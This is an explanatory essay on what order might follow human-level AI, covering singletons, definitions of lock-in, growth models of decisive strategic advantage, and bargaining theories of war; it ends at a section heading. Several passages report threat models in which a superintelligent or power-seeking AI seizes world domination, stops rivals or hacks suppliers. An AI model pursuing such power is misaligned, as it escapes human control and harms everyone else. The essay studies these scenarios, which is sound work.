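# After human-level machine intelligence: whether many minds could reach a stable order, and what lock-in would mean

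## The question and its terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Most of the debate about it concerns when it will arrive and whether its builders can control it. A smaller body of work deals with what happens afterwards, over centuries and far longer. A world with AGI would contain a great many artificial minds alongside human ones. These minds might settle into a lasting arrangement, fall under the rule of a single power, or keep changing without end, as human societies have so far. Nobody has observed such a world, so the arguments come mainly from economics, game theory, evolutionary theory and the history of states. They apply to AGI only to the extent that their assumptions hold for it.

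Life on Earth could go on for millions of years, and life in space perhaps for trillions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, set side by side five claims about what might become of intelligent life in that time:

- Humanity almost certainly dies out within a million years.
- Darwinian pressure spreads intelligent life through the stars and bends it toward maximal reproductive fitness.
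- Moral reflection reliably brings intelligent beings to one particular goal, such as the greatest happiness of all creatures.
- The choices of intelligent beings stay unpredictable for ever, so that at no date could anyone foretell the next thousand years.
- Societies can stabilise many of their features for millions or trillions of years, but in many different shapes, and early events decide which shape.

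If the long-run future is extinction, Darwinian selection or moral convergence, it hardly depends on what people do this century. If it is permanently unpredictable, nothing anyone does will ever settle it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that it could become stable in any of many forms. That would make the present an unusually important time, because the long-run future is still undecided and could be decided fairly soon.

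Their claim is about what AGI would make feasible, and they say little about what is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution whose goal they could not later revise, or perhaps most people, given long enough to think, would end up with similar ideas of the good. They consider permanent unpredictability unlikely, but they grant that one could reasonably argue for extinction, reproductive fitness or moral convergence as the eventual outcome. Moral convergence could even weaken their own claim. If every institution that does philosophy seriously comes to behave in much the same way, then only those that refuse to pursue some philosophical questions could keep widely different values. So the five claims are less exclusive than they look in the list, because many kinds of stable order may be possible even if strong forces push toward one of them.

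### One power or several

The clause about cost in the definition of AGI matters because a machine that operates as well as a surgeon at ten times the price does not replace her. Once the machine is also cheaper, a hospital can do without surgeons, and by the same reasoning a government can do without clerks and soldiers. Finnveden and colleagues do not need superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, for their argument. They also allow that the tools for making an institution last might arrive some time after AGI.

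One possible answer to who would hold power in such a world is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that kept the peace and was otherwise barely noticeable would all qualify. The term covers much more than world government, but it would exclude a government of the whole Earth if independent space colonies lay within reach.

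In a multipolar world, several independent actors hold power and none can dictate to all the others. Whether a world is multipolar depends little on how many minds it contains. A singleton may contain billions of agents who pursue their own ends, as a liberal state does, and a multipolar world may consist of two governments.

The border between the two is also less sharp than the terms suggest. Bostrom counts a moral code as a singleton if everyone adopts it because its followers favour one another, and if it is prescriptive enough to coordinate action worldwide. He even counts a world in which all advanced cultures have come to share the same fundamental values. Moral convergence would then produce a singleton without a ruler. Several great powers that bound themselves tightly enough by treaty would also form one. Whether many powers can maintain a lasting order without becoming a singleton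 therefore depends partly on how tightly they must bind themselves to make it last.

### Equilibrium and stability

Game theory offers a first approximation to what "lasting" means. A Nash equilibrium, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices, one for each actor, such that no actor would do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Suppose that two powers, A and B, each decide whether to build a new weapon. With invented payoffs, A's first and B's second, the game looks like this:

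| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both hold back, each gets 4, and a side that armed alone would get 3. Neither has a reason to arm, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual arming is also an equilibrium, because each gets 2 and a side that disarmed alone would get 0. Both powers prefer mutual restraint, but once both have armed, neither gains by disarming alone. A game can therefore have more than one equilibrium, and an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it.

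The outcome depends on how much the two powers trust each other. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain itself. A's expected payoff is then 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from arming, so restraint is better only if p is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3 the two choices are equally good, and there is a third equilibrium in which each side chooses at random, restraining itself with probability 2/3.

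An equilibrium also need not last. Suppose someone invents a weapon that makes a first strike much safer, raising the payoff to arming alone from 3 to 5. Each power now does better by arming, whatever the other does. Mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium, so both arm and each gets 2, although neither has changed its goals.

Over a million years, the table's omissions start to matter. It has two fixed players with fixed preferences, whereas real actors grow, split, die out or copy themselves, and may come to want something else. It also includes only the players' payoffs. If the players are governments staffed by machines, an equilibrium can suit all of them and leave ordinary people with nothing. The Nash condition covers only moves that one actor makes alone, so it can hold even when two powers in an arms race would both gain by disarming together.

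A stable order is an arrangement that will very probably last for a very long time, because no actor or coalition able to overturn it would gain by doing so. How probable that is depends on what the forecaster knows. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours run their course, but who still treats the weather or the exact DNA of future people as chance. An order can also be stable against some disturbances but not others. For example, an institution's values might survive everything except a vote by a particular group of people to change them.

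In the example, an invention upset the balance. Such upsets would end at technological maturity, the point at which civilisation has discovered all major technologies. Finnveden and colleagues take the idea from Bostrom, and for their purpose a technology is major if its arrival could shift a great deal of power. Maturity would stop new inventions from altering the payoffs, but it would not make an order good or even peaceful. This assumes that such a point exists, though a weaker assumption may be enough, since change would slow anyway as fewer inventions remained to be found.

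### Three accounts of lock-in

People who write about the long run often describe a lasting outcome as "locked in", but they do not all mean the same thing. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord speaks of lock-in when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change" (quoted in Finnveden et al.). His test is whether anyone is still able to change them.

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by what an observer could predict. An important feature of the long-term future is locked in at some moment if it was notably uncertain before and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial chance afterwards. Human extinction would count as lock-in, as would many independent groups of space settlers leaving in different directions, if that made global coordination permanently impossible.

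They worry especially about value lock-in. This happens when powerful actors, who might once have come to adopt many different values, now all hold values from a much smaller set, and very probably no powerful actor will ever adopt values outside it. Value lock-in could matter without being permanent, for example if those values prevailed for a billion years, until Earth's descendants met an alien civilisation.

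The philosopher William MacAskill prefers a looser idea. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research organisation working on the transition to advanced AI, he looks for effects that meet three conditions. They could easily have failed to happen, they will in expectation last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole life, and they change how valuable we should expect the future to be, even very far ahead. A permanent change that made the future neither better nor worse in expectation would not qualify.

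Accounts of lock-in differ over a world ruler who does not age, whom nobody can remove, and who could rewrite any law tomorrow but predictably never will. If lock-in means that change is almost impossible, the answer depends on whose options one considers, since the ruler can change the laws but his subjects cannot. Finnveden and colleagues avoid Ord's definition because of this difficulty, which is worse with artificial minds, since an AI built to dislike amending a constitution is in some sense still able to amend it. Their own definition counts the ruler's rise as a lock-in event, because many futures were open before he took power and few are open after. MacAskill reaches the same verdict, and regards people in power who could change course but won't as among the central cases the word ought to cover.

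If the ruler is instead undecided, he may hand power back or spend a century thinking. An observer cannot yet say where the world will end up, so lock-in of its values, as Finnveden and colleagues define it, may not have happened. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill still counts the dictatorship as a clear case of persistent path dependence, because a dictator may well want to entrench himself and never has to hear an opposing argument. MacAskill similarly argues that whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligence would affect the expected value of the future, even though the regime might later change dramatically.

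MacAskill does not present this as a deep disagreement. He calls the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best he knows, and treats lock-in as a large amount of predictable path dependence. There is no sharp line between lock-in and predictable path dependence, because nobody has specified how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant".

Finnveden and colleagues admit that defining lock-in by prediction has a drawback. A society that has reflected at length on its values and remains open to argument may be as predictable as one that hastily made its first guess permanent, so their definition, unlike Ord's, does not distinguish them. That seems acceptable for asking whether an order will last, because a forecast needs only the probability of change. But whether it is good that the order lasts depends mostly on the difference between those two societies.

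### Where the question came from

The economist Robin Hanson worked out parts of the problem in the 1990s. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, supposed that people learn to copy human brains into computers before they learn to build human-level AI. These copies, or uploads, would be fast and cheap to make, so Darwinian evolution could again become a powerful force on human values. Most uploads would value life even when it was hard or short, and wages would fall while total wealth rose. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applied similar reasoning to space. Where nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed star systems, only colonists whose strategy gives the highest sustainable speed tend to stay near the frontier, whatever the others had hoped to do there. Bostrom took up both ideas in the following decade, in a paper on the future of human evolution and in his note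 on singletons. In the note, he cites Hanson's colonisation race among the problems that a world without central coordination might be unable to solve.

The subject has had a regular meeting only since 2025. David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit held a workshop on "post-AGI civilizational equilibria" on 14 July that year at ICML, a large machine-learning conference (Schaeffer, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, 2025). In their announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the organisers said they hoped for insight into which positive equilibria are stable, "if any".

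Two of the talks clashed directly, according to *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, a summary from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. Morgan MacInnes, presenting work with Allan Dafoe, argued from history that technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their citizens. Liam Patell responded, using evolutionary game theory, that equilibria can preserve citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. The two positions are compatible if the pressure depends on how many states are competing.

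Duvenaud told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that there is "still basically no plan or positive vision out there", and that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI. He worried that the workshop would give the impression that experts were calmly dealing with the matter, and he regretted not having pushed the speakers for more precise hypotheses. This is the judgement of one organiser who wants to draw more people into the field, but he had just heard a full day of proposals from people who work on the problem.

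A second workshop followed in San Diego on 3 December 2025. Its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, contains a draft programme that put more weight on economics and culture. The organisers returned to the original question for the third workshop, in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026. Their call for applications, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, includes the question of whether any equilibria "preserve non-competitive human values", and lists talks on military instability, bargaining at scale and what a typical, reasonably good future would look like. They do not appear to have published any results from that meeting by early October 2026.

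## Whether one actor would outgrow the rest

Restraint between powers can break down when someone invents a better weapon. It can also break down without any attack, if one power's economy keeps growing faster than the others' until the others combined are too small to resist it. Whether a small lead becomes a large one depends on how an actor's size affects its growth.

### When a lead widens

Let x be an actor's size, measured for instance by its output or its stock of machines. A simple law of growth is

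dx/dt = a·x^(1+β)

where a is a positive constant and β expresses whether size helps or hinders. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, a·x^β. If β is above 0, larger actors grow faster in percentage terms, and the leader's relative lead widens. At β = 0 everyone grows at the same rate and the ratio between them never changes. Below 0 the smaller actor grows faster, and the ratio falls towards 1.

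Suppose that two actors start at 1.1 and 1.0, with a = 1:

| β | Size at time t, from starting size s | Sizes at t = 0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s / (1 − s·t) | 110 and 10 | 11 |
| 0 | s·e^t | 2.71 and 2.46 | 1.1 |
| −1 | s + t | 2.0 and 1.9 | 1.05 |

With β = 1, a 10 per cent lead has become an elevenfold one. Under the formula, the leader then reaches infinity at about t = 0.91. No real economy can do this, so the law must fail before then.

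In all three cases the follower retraces the leader's path after a fixed delay of roughly a tenth of a unit of time, which is how long the leader would have needed to grow from 1.0 to 1.1. The amount of growth during that delay changes. If growth is steady over the delay, the ratio of the leader's size to the follower's is 2 raised to the power (delay ÷ doubling time). A six-month lead makes the leader about 1 per cent larger when economies double every 30 years, but would make it 64 times as large if they doubled every month.

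Several things can end such a phase. The leader may reach a physical limit, such as the energy or raw materials available to it, letting a follower with room to grow catch up. The follower may copy or steal the leader's technology and so grow faster than its own size would allow. Trade can merge separate economies, so that x describes a group of countries rather than any one of them.

### Bostrom's argument

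In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the first project to build a machine more intelligent than humans might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". He defined the machine's rate of improvement as optimisation power, the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it further. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the book, explains that at a crossover point much of the effort starts to come from the machine itself, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. Bostrom also expected recalcitrance to fall, and concluded that a fast or medium-speed takeoff was likely, though he could not exclude a slow one.

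The rest of the argument compares how long the first system takes to gain power with how long it takes for a second system to appear. If the first period is short relative to the second, nobody is yet in a position to resist the first system. *The polarity problem*, which poses the question in these terms, adds that a power-seeking system would presumably use its lead to stop rivals from gaining comparable power, which would result in a singleton.

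In *Superintelligence 7*, the reading group's session on this argument, Katja Grace (2014) objected that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. She also asked why anyone who expects investments to grow at a steady exponential rate should expect intelligence to explode. One participant answered that a mind investing in its own design is a new kind of investment, and that modern economic growth would look explosive to a premodern society.

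In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive would still command only a modest fraction of world output. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize other people's. He saw one realistic path to dominance, a sudden change in the relative value of resources. If AI research capacity went from a small part of the economy to most of it, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could find itself with 90 per cent. The change would have to be fast and unexpected, because otherwise everyone else would invest too.

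An actor may also have such an advantage and not use it. Participants in the session discussed the United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe. A third recalled Bostrom's point that a government would probably decline an even chance of hegemony or destruction, while an AI that wanted the resources of the whole universe might accept it.

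### Outgrowing the world through trade and investment

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson of Forethought, examines whether a country could outgrow the others without aggression. It deliberately leaves aside whether other countries would intervene by force. Davidson starts from the premise that AGI would let a society turn output into more labour far faster than it can with people. If an economy can double its workers along with its machines, output doubles too, which corresponds to β = 0. A growing research effort also improves technology, which pushes β above 0. Davidson draws his curves with β = 1, but notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

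The first complication is trade, which can stop the largest actor from outgrowing the rest. Suppose five actors, one of size 1.1 and four of size 1.0, with β = 1 and a = 1. If each grows alone, the largest overtakes the other four combined at about t = 0.88, when it has reached 33 and each of them 8.25. If the other four instead pool their economies from the start, they grow as a single actor of size 4 and reach 20 by t = 0.2, when the former leader is at 1.4. This is why Davidson sets the threshold at half of world output. The United States, with about a quarter, could not outgrow a trading bloc of everyone else on its own.

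It might pass the threshold, though. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. (A share of a quarter can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73 per cent.) The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, and a bloc led by China could pass half if China took the lead in AI.

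A leader that stopped trading would lose access to things it cannot make. For example, nobody can produce the most advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML, and rediscovering what ASML knows would take time. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts everyone's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of the remaining output. If output were by then doubling every year, or even every week, the leader would soon make up the loss. It could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a trade deal that preserved its lead.

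Davidson also considers whether members of a winning bloc would fear being outgrown in turn. Of 100 people with equal shares, 51 could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the bloc. He thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country has a government to stop part of its economy from breaking away. That answer works better for a country than for an alliance, whose members would be relying on each other's future goodwill.

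Even a huge lead in output might be temporary, since technology has limits and laggards would eventually reach them too, but claiming resources in space could make it permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it is available only in space. A country that produced 90 per cent of world output and claimed 90 per cent of the solar system would keep that share after its technological lead was gone. Whether a country with 60 per cent of output could claim nearly everything is less clear, and Davidson leaves the question open. MacAskill's essay for Forethought explains that a permanent lead would favour stability because the hegemon would no longer have to fear disruption from outside its borders.

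A single company would have to grow more to overtake the rest of the world. Davidson supposes that a company has a monopoly on the best AI and acquires a trillion dollars of physical capital, against about 400 trillion in the rest of the world. To overtake the rest within nine months, its capital would have to double every month, reaching 512 trillion. He had estimated a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AGI. He later added that the starting point should be the more capable AI available after a burst of rapid software improvement, which makes the scenario more plausible, though he still thinks it unlikely.

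### Whether copying keeps pace with invention

Davidson is least sure about the spread of technology. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century because they could adopt what others had invented. AI has spread the same way. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, the announcement alone made it easier for others to build similar models. If a country sells access to its AI, foreigners can train their own models on the output, and if it sells robots, buyers can take them apart to learn how they work.

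Commercial incentives also make it harder for one country to outgrow the rest. AGI would supply plenty of thinking, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials lie outside any one country. American firms would compete to direct German factories, and the resulting robots would build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to ban its own companies from making their most profitable sales. Davidson concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world if it made a concerted effort to block the spread of technology, but that it may well not make that effort.

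The idea that innovations spread too widely for one project to win is much older. Hanson defended it in 2008 in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a single self-improving AI to pull ahead of everyone. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (AI Impacts, 2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo summarised the position as he had often heard it. On this view, sudden jumps in technology are rare, and one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. AI should therefore resemble the industrial revolution, with many projects trading and stealing each other's advances.

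Kokotajlo disagreed, arguing that one actor could win even if AI progress resembled the industrial revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. A few months later he realised that a key argument in the piece had an important flaw. He explains the flaw and offers an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo argued that if a country makes progress at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers who take its products apart still work at human speed, so a machine is obsolete by the time they understand it. A six-month lead would then resemble a 50-year military lead. Davidson replied that copying starts from clues, so whatever speeds up invention should speed up copying at least as much. Kokotajlo had been picturing a country with superintelligence facing humans without it, and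 he agreed that copying might go almost 100 times as fast if every country had its own AI workforce. Davidson accepted that a rival whose AI was six months behind might be too slow during a software explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own programs.

Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about how quickly the physical economy would follow. Improvements in software may run out, and the laggards would then obtain equally good AI. If building up factories and robots still took many years, they would have time to catch up. Davidson thought that the leader would need physical capital to double in less than about three months. He also thought that companies such as ASML could demand a large share of the leader's profits, since they could wait for the second-placed AI developer instead. Kokotajlo expected superintelligent AI to get around such companies by buying, hacking or outcompeting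 them. He called the scenario behind his estimates of speed an "extremely unconfident best guess". On this account, a lead is most dangerous when capital can double within the time it takes others to obtain comparable AI.

### Diminishing returns

Beren Millidge, in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), doubts that the early race would be so lopsided. He argues that a leader can pull away only if its capability doubles in much less time than its lead over the nearest competitor. Early theorists assumed doubling times of seconds to hours because they pictured a mind thinking at the speed of a computer chip. Today's models produce at most a few thousand words or word fragments per second, and training a successor commonly takes three to six months. In a close race, the leader would have time to train only one or two successors.

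He also suspects that returns to self-improvement diminish, so that β is below 0. Developers of language models must double their resources for each further fixed reduction in prediction error. Algorithms have improved at a roughly constant percentage per year, but the field has grown rapidly over the same period, so sustaining that rate may take ever more effort. As far as Millidge knows, computer chips are a counterexample, since their performance grew exponentially for decades without a matching exponential rise in spending and staff. He adds that an AI might learn new skills without retraining, which would shorten the cycle considerably.

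A leader might pull further ahead without a decisive moment by compounding its head start, as players do in empire-building video games, where more land brings more people, more science and more conquest. Large human organisations lose some of this advantage to internal conflict and poor communication. Copies of one AI might share a goal and exchange information at computer speeds, so they could keep the benefits of scale for longer. However, in Millidge's economic model of this process, capital grows exponentially, which is the case β = 0, so a 10 per cent lead stays at 10 per cent. For the lead to keep widening as he describes, β must stay above 0.

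Even then, an actor that could defeat any single rival might still lose to several at once, and the rivals have reason to combine before it outgrows them all. Millidge therefore thinks a small group of powerful AI systems is more likely than a singleton, though he considers confidence in such predictions "foolhardy".

### What the current data show

The best available measurements of how long a technological lead lasts come from AI developers, though they are not yet competing for control of the world. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of language models into a single Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee's finding that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The longest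 lead in that period, held by o1, lasted just over three months. These figures are per model, so a company that replaces its own best model also shortens the median.

The lag between closed models and models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, is a direct measure of how technology spreads. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, measured in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

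The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, cautions that standard evaluations run models in simpler software than the tools developers train them to use. Neither problem would increase the lag from months to many years.

Whether a lag of months is large or small depends on the speed of growth. If an actor's power doubled at the rates below, and followers travelled the same path, the leader would be ahead by these factors:

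| Doubling time | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 1 year | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 5 |
| 1 month | 16 | 128 |

So the short lags that Epoch measures support Hanson and Millidge only if growth stays fairly slow. With monthly doubling, a four-month lag would be enough for Kokotajlo's scenario.

It therefore matters whether AI has begun to speed up AI research. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the rate of progress on the index nearly doubled around April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers. These new methods could explain the speedup without any help from automated researchers. A feedback loop should also make progress keep accelerating,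 and Epoch AI's scores show no sign of that up to the spring of 2026. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 the following April, a rate of about 13 points a year.

This is weak evidence against a feedback loop. Index points have no fixed relation to research productivity, and the uncertainty around each model's score is several points wide. Inputs were also growing. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. Steady progress on rapidly rising inputs is consistent with Millidge's suspicion of diminishing returns, but also with a contribution from AI researchers that was still too small to visibly speed up progress.

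### Laboratories and powers

The leader on the index has changed often, but since 2023 every model at the frontier has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. A company can therefore lose its lead within weeks while its country stays ahead for years. Frequent changes at the top are good evidence against one laboratory outgrowing the rest, but little evidence about whether one country could.

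Owning the best model does not make a laboratory the strongest power, because it depends on chips, electricity and buildings that mostly belong to others, and its government can tax it, restrict its sales or take it over. It also earns its revenue by letting customers use its models, many of them abroad, so its sales share part of the advantage with other countries. To turn a laboratory's lead into one power's lead over others, someone would have to withhold the best systems and use them to build factories, energy supplies and weapons before rivals obtained their own. A state could order this more easily than a company could, and a small group that had seized control of a state might have fewer scruples about the harm to everyone else.

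## Peace and war among near-equals, on Earth and in space

A power that is falling behind can attack while it still has a fair chance of winning, and its rival, knowing this, may strike first. If such wars kept happening, only one power would eventually remain, whatever their growth rates, so a multipolar world can last only if something stops its members from fighting.

### Why states that could settle go to war

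War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) saw this waste as the central puzzle about war. He imagines two people bargaining over $100. Either can choose to fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

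More generally, let p be A's chance of winning, and let c_A and c_B be what each side would lose by fighting, win or lose, as a share of what is at stake. Both sides then prefer peace to war if A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. Such a range exists whenever fighting brings some loss, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the two can divide the prize or compensate each other. So wanting the same territory, or having no world government to stop them, does little to explain why two rational states went to war. Something must also have kept them from reaching a deal inside the range.

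Fearon finds two plausible obstacles. The first is that states know things about their own strength and resolve that others do not, and they have reasons to mislead. In 1903 Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because its leaders believed that Japan would not dare to attack. Japan judged both armies more accurately, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from an agreement but cannot trust each other to keep it.

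AI may make secrecy a bigger problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence. It points out that satellites can show roughly how much computing power a rival has, but not which algorithms the rival is running. Spies could uncover some of that information.

Better information would not be enough to prevent war. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, long after the fighters should have learned each other's strength. In 1939, Britain became more willing to fight because it was growing more certain of what Hitler wanted. Even minds that understood each other perfectly could face a commitment problem.

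### When power shifts

Suppose A is rising and B is declining, and they divide benefits worth 1 in every period. A would win a war today with probability p, and a war in any later period with a higher probability, p′. The winner takes all the benefits from then on, and war reduces B's payoff by c. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight B gives to the next period's benefits relative to this period's. All payoffs, and the reduction c, are averages per period over the whole future.

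If B attacks now, it can expect 1 − p − c. If it waits, the most A can do is to give it everything this period, which makes up a fraction 1 − δ of B's whole future. After that A is stronger, and will offer B only just enough to keep it from fighting, which is 1 − p′ − c. B therefore attacks if

(1 − p − c) > (1 − δ) + δ(1 − p′ − c).

This is Fearon's condition in slightly different notation. With p = 0.5, c = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, attacking is worth 0.4 to B. If A's chance of winning is about to rise to 0.55, waiting is worth up to 0.415, so there is peace. If it is about to rise to 0.6, waiting is worth at most 0.37, so B attacks.

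One can also ask how much A would have to give B in this period to make waiting as good as attacking:

| A's future chance of winning (p′) | Share of this period's benefits B needs, δ = 0.9 | Share B needs, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 49% | 139% |
| 0.55 | 85% | 535% |
| 0.60 | 130% | 1,030% |

In this model, war follows wherever the figure is above 100 per cent, because A cannot hand over more than there is. This happens even though neither side misjudges the other's strength or intentions. B fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once A is stronger, and A cannot credibly promise to be generous then. Fearon stresses that this can lead B to fight even if it does not fear a later attack.

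The right-hand column shows the danger of fast technological change. If the same shift in power arrives ten times as quickly, the period before it is a tenth as long, so δ rises from 0.9 to about 0.99. A then has far less to offer B before the shift, and even a rise from 0.5 to 0.51 brings war. Slower change helps for the same reason. With δ at 0.9, a single jump from 0.5 to 0.6 would provoke an attack, but A can rise to 0.55 and then to 0.6 without provoking one.

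These thresholds also depend on who benefits from peace after the shift. In Fearon's model, A sets the terms and keeps the whole bargaining surplus, which is the total that the two sides save by not fighting. Powell's more general rule is that war is unavoidable if the shift in power within one period exceeds this surplus. If war costs each side 0.1, the surplus is 0.2, and with δ at 0.9 war becomes unavoidable only when p′ is above about 0.77. Between 0.57 and 0.77, peace is possible if B can count on getting a large enough part of the surplus later. Peace in this wide range can therefore depend on institutions that protect the weaker side.

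Greater losses from war can also keep the peace. If c is 0.5 or more, B expects to gain nothing by attacking an equal and will accept almost any terms. Nuclear weapons plausibly have this effect, as long as both sides could still retaliate after a first strike. This reasoning fails if B expects to be wiped out rather than given a bad deal, because then even a ruinous war may look better than waiting.

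Historians have found preventive motives behind many wars. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor, who wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power. But they seem at first to have hoped that Russia would back down, so Fearon concludes that the fear made them more willing to risk war and did not cause it by itself.

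Superintelligence could bring a larger shift than any of these. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives a better than even chance that a country which develops it alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Other states could then no longer punish that country for breaking its promises. If p′ is close to 1, the leader probably cannot concede enough beforehand to prevent a war, unless war would do its rivals so much harm that they would not fight anyway. The paper's estimate is one writer's judgement and depends on the disputed questions about growth and copying.

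The leader could also make its rivals stronger. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. Fearon explains this as a way to remove the motive for preventive war. A country ahead in AI could give rivals access to its models or chips, which would reduce p′ itself. It would have to do this while the rivals could still use them to defend themselves.

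### Attack, defence and the cost of standing guard

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of taking things by force and of holding on to them. Fearon shows that its effect on peace depends on what the advantage consists of, although people often assume that peace is safer when defence has the advantage. If new weapons make stalemate less likely and total victory and total defeat both more likely, states that care mostly about survival may become more cautious. If the only change is that attacking takes fewer resources, the range of deals both sides would accept narrows but does not disappear.

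The serious problem arises when whoever strikes first is more likely to win. Suppose war costs each side 0.1 and the two are otherwise equal. Without a first-strike advantage, both prefer peace if A's share is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the attacker wins 55 per cent of the time, the range shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.55. At 60 per cent it vanishes, and no division is safe from attack. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but who would each shoot the other in the back if they could. Repeated dealings do not help, because the victim of the first betrayal does not survive to retaliate.

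He doubts that such an extreme case explains many wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders believed strongly in the value of striking first, they did not reason that one side would always want to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. They had been at peace for years with the same weapons. Powell treats a first-strike advantage as another case of shifting power, because a state that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to strike first. AI could create such an advantage by letting a state disable an enemy's forces within minutes, or remove it by making forces easier to hide and replace.

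Powell describes another cause of war, which matters more the longer an arrangement is supposed to last. Deterring an attack means paying for weapons every year, and a state may prefer one war that removes the threat. If each of two powers spends 1 per cent of its output on deterrence, and a war would cost the winner ten years' output, then after a thousand years the weapons will have cost as much as the war. Human governments rarely plan that far ahead, but a ruler who did not age, or an institution run by AI, might. A war would be worth fighting only if the chance of losing were small enough and victory ended the need for weapons. Still, a lasting balance of power has to be cheap to maintain as well as hard to overturn.

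### Coalitions that cannot afford to betray anyone

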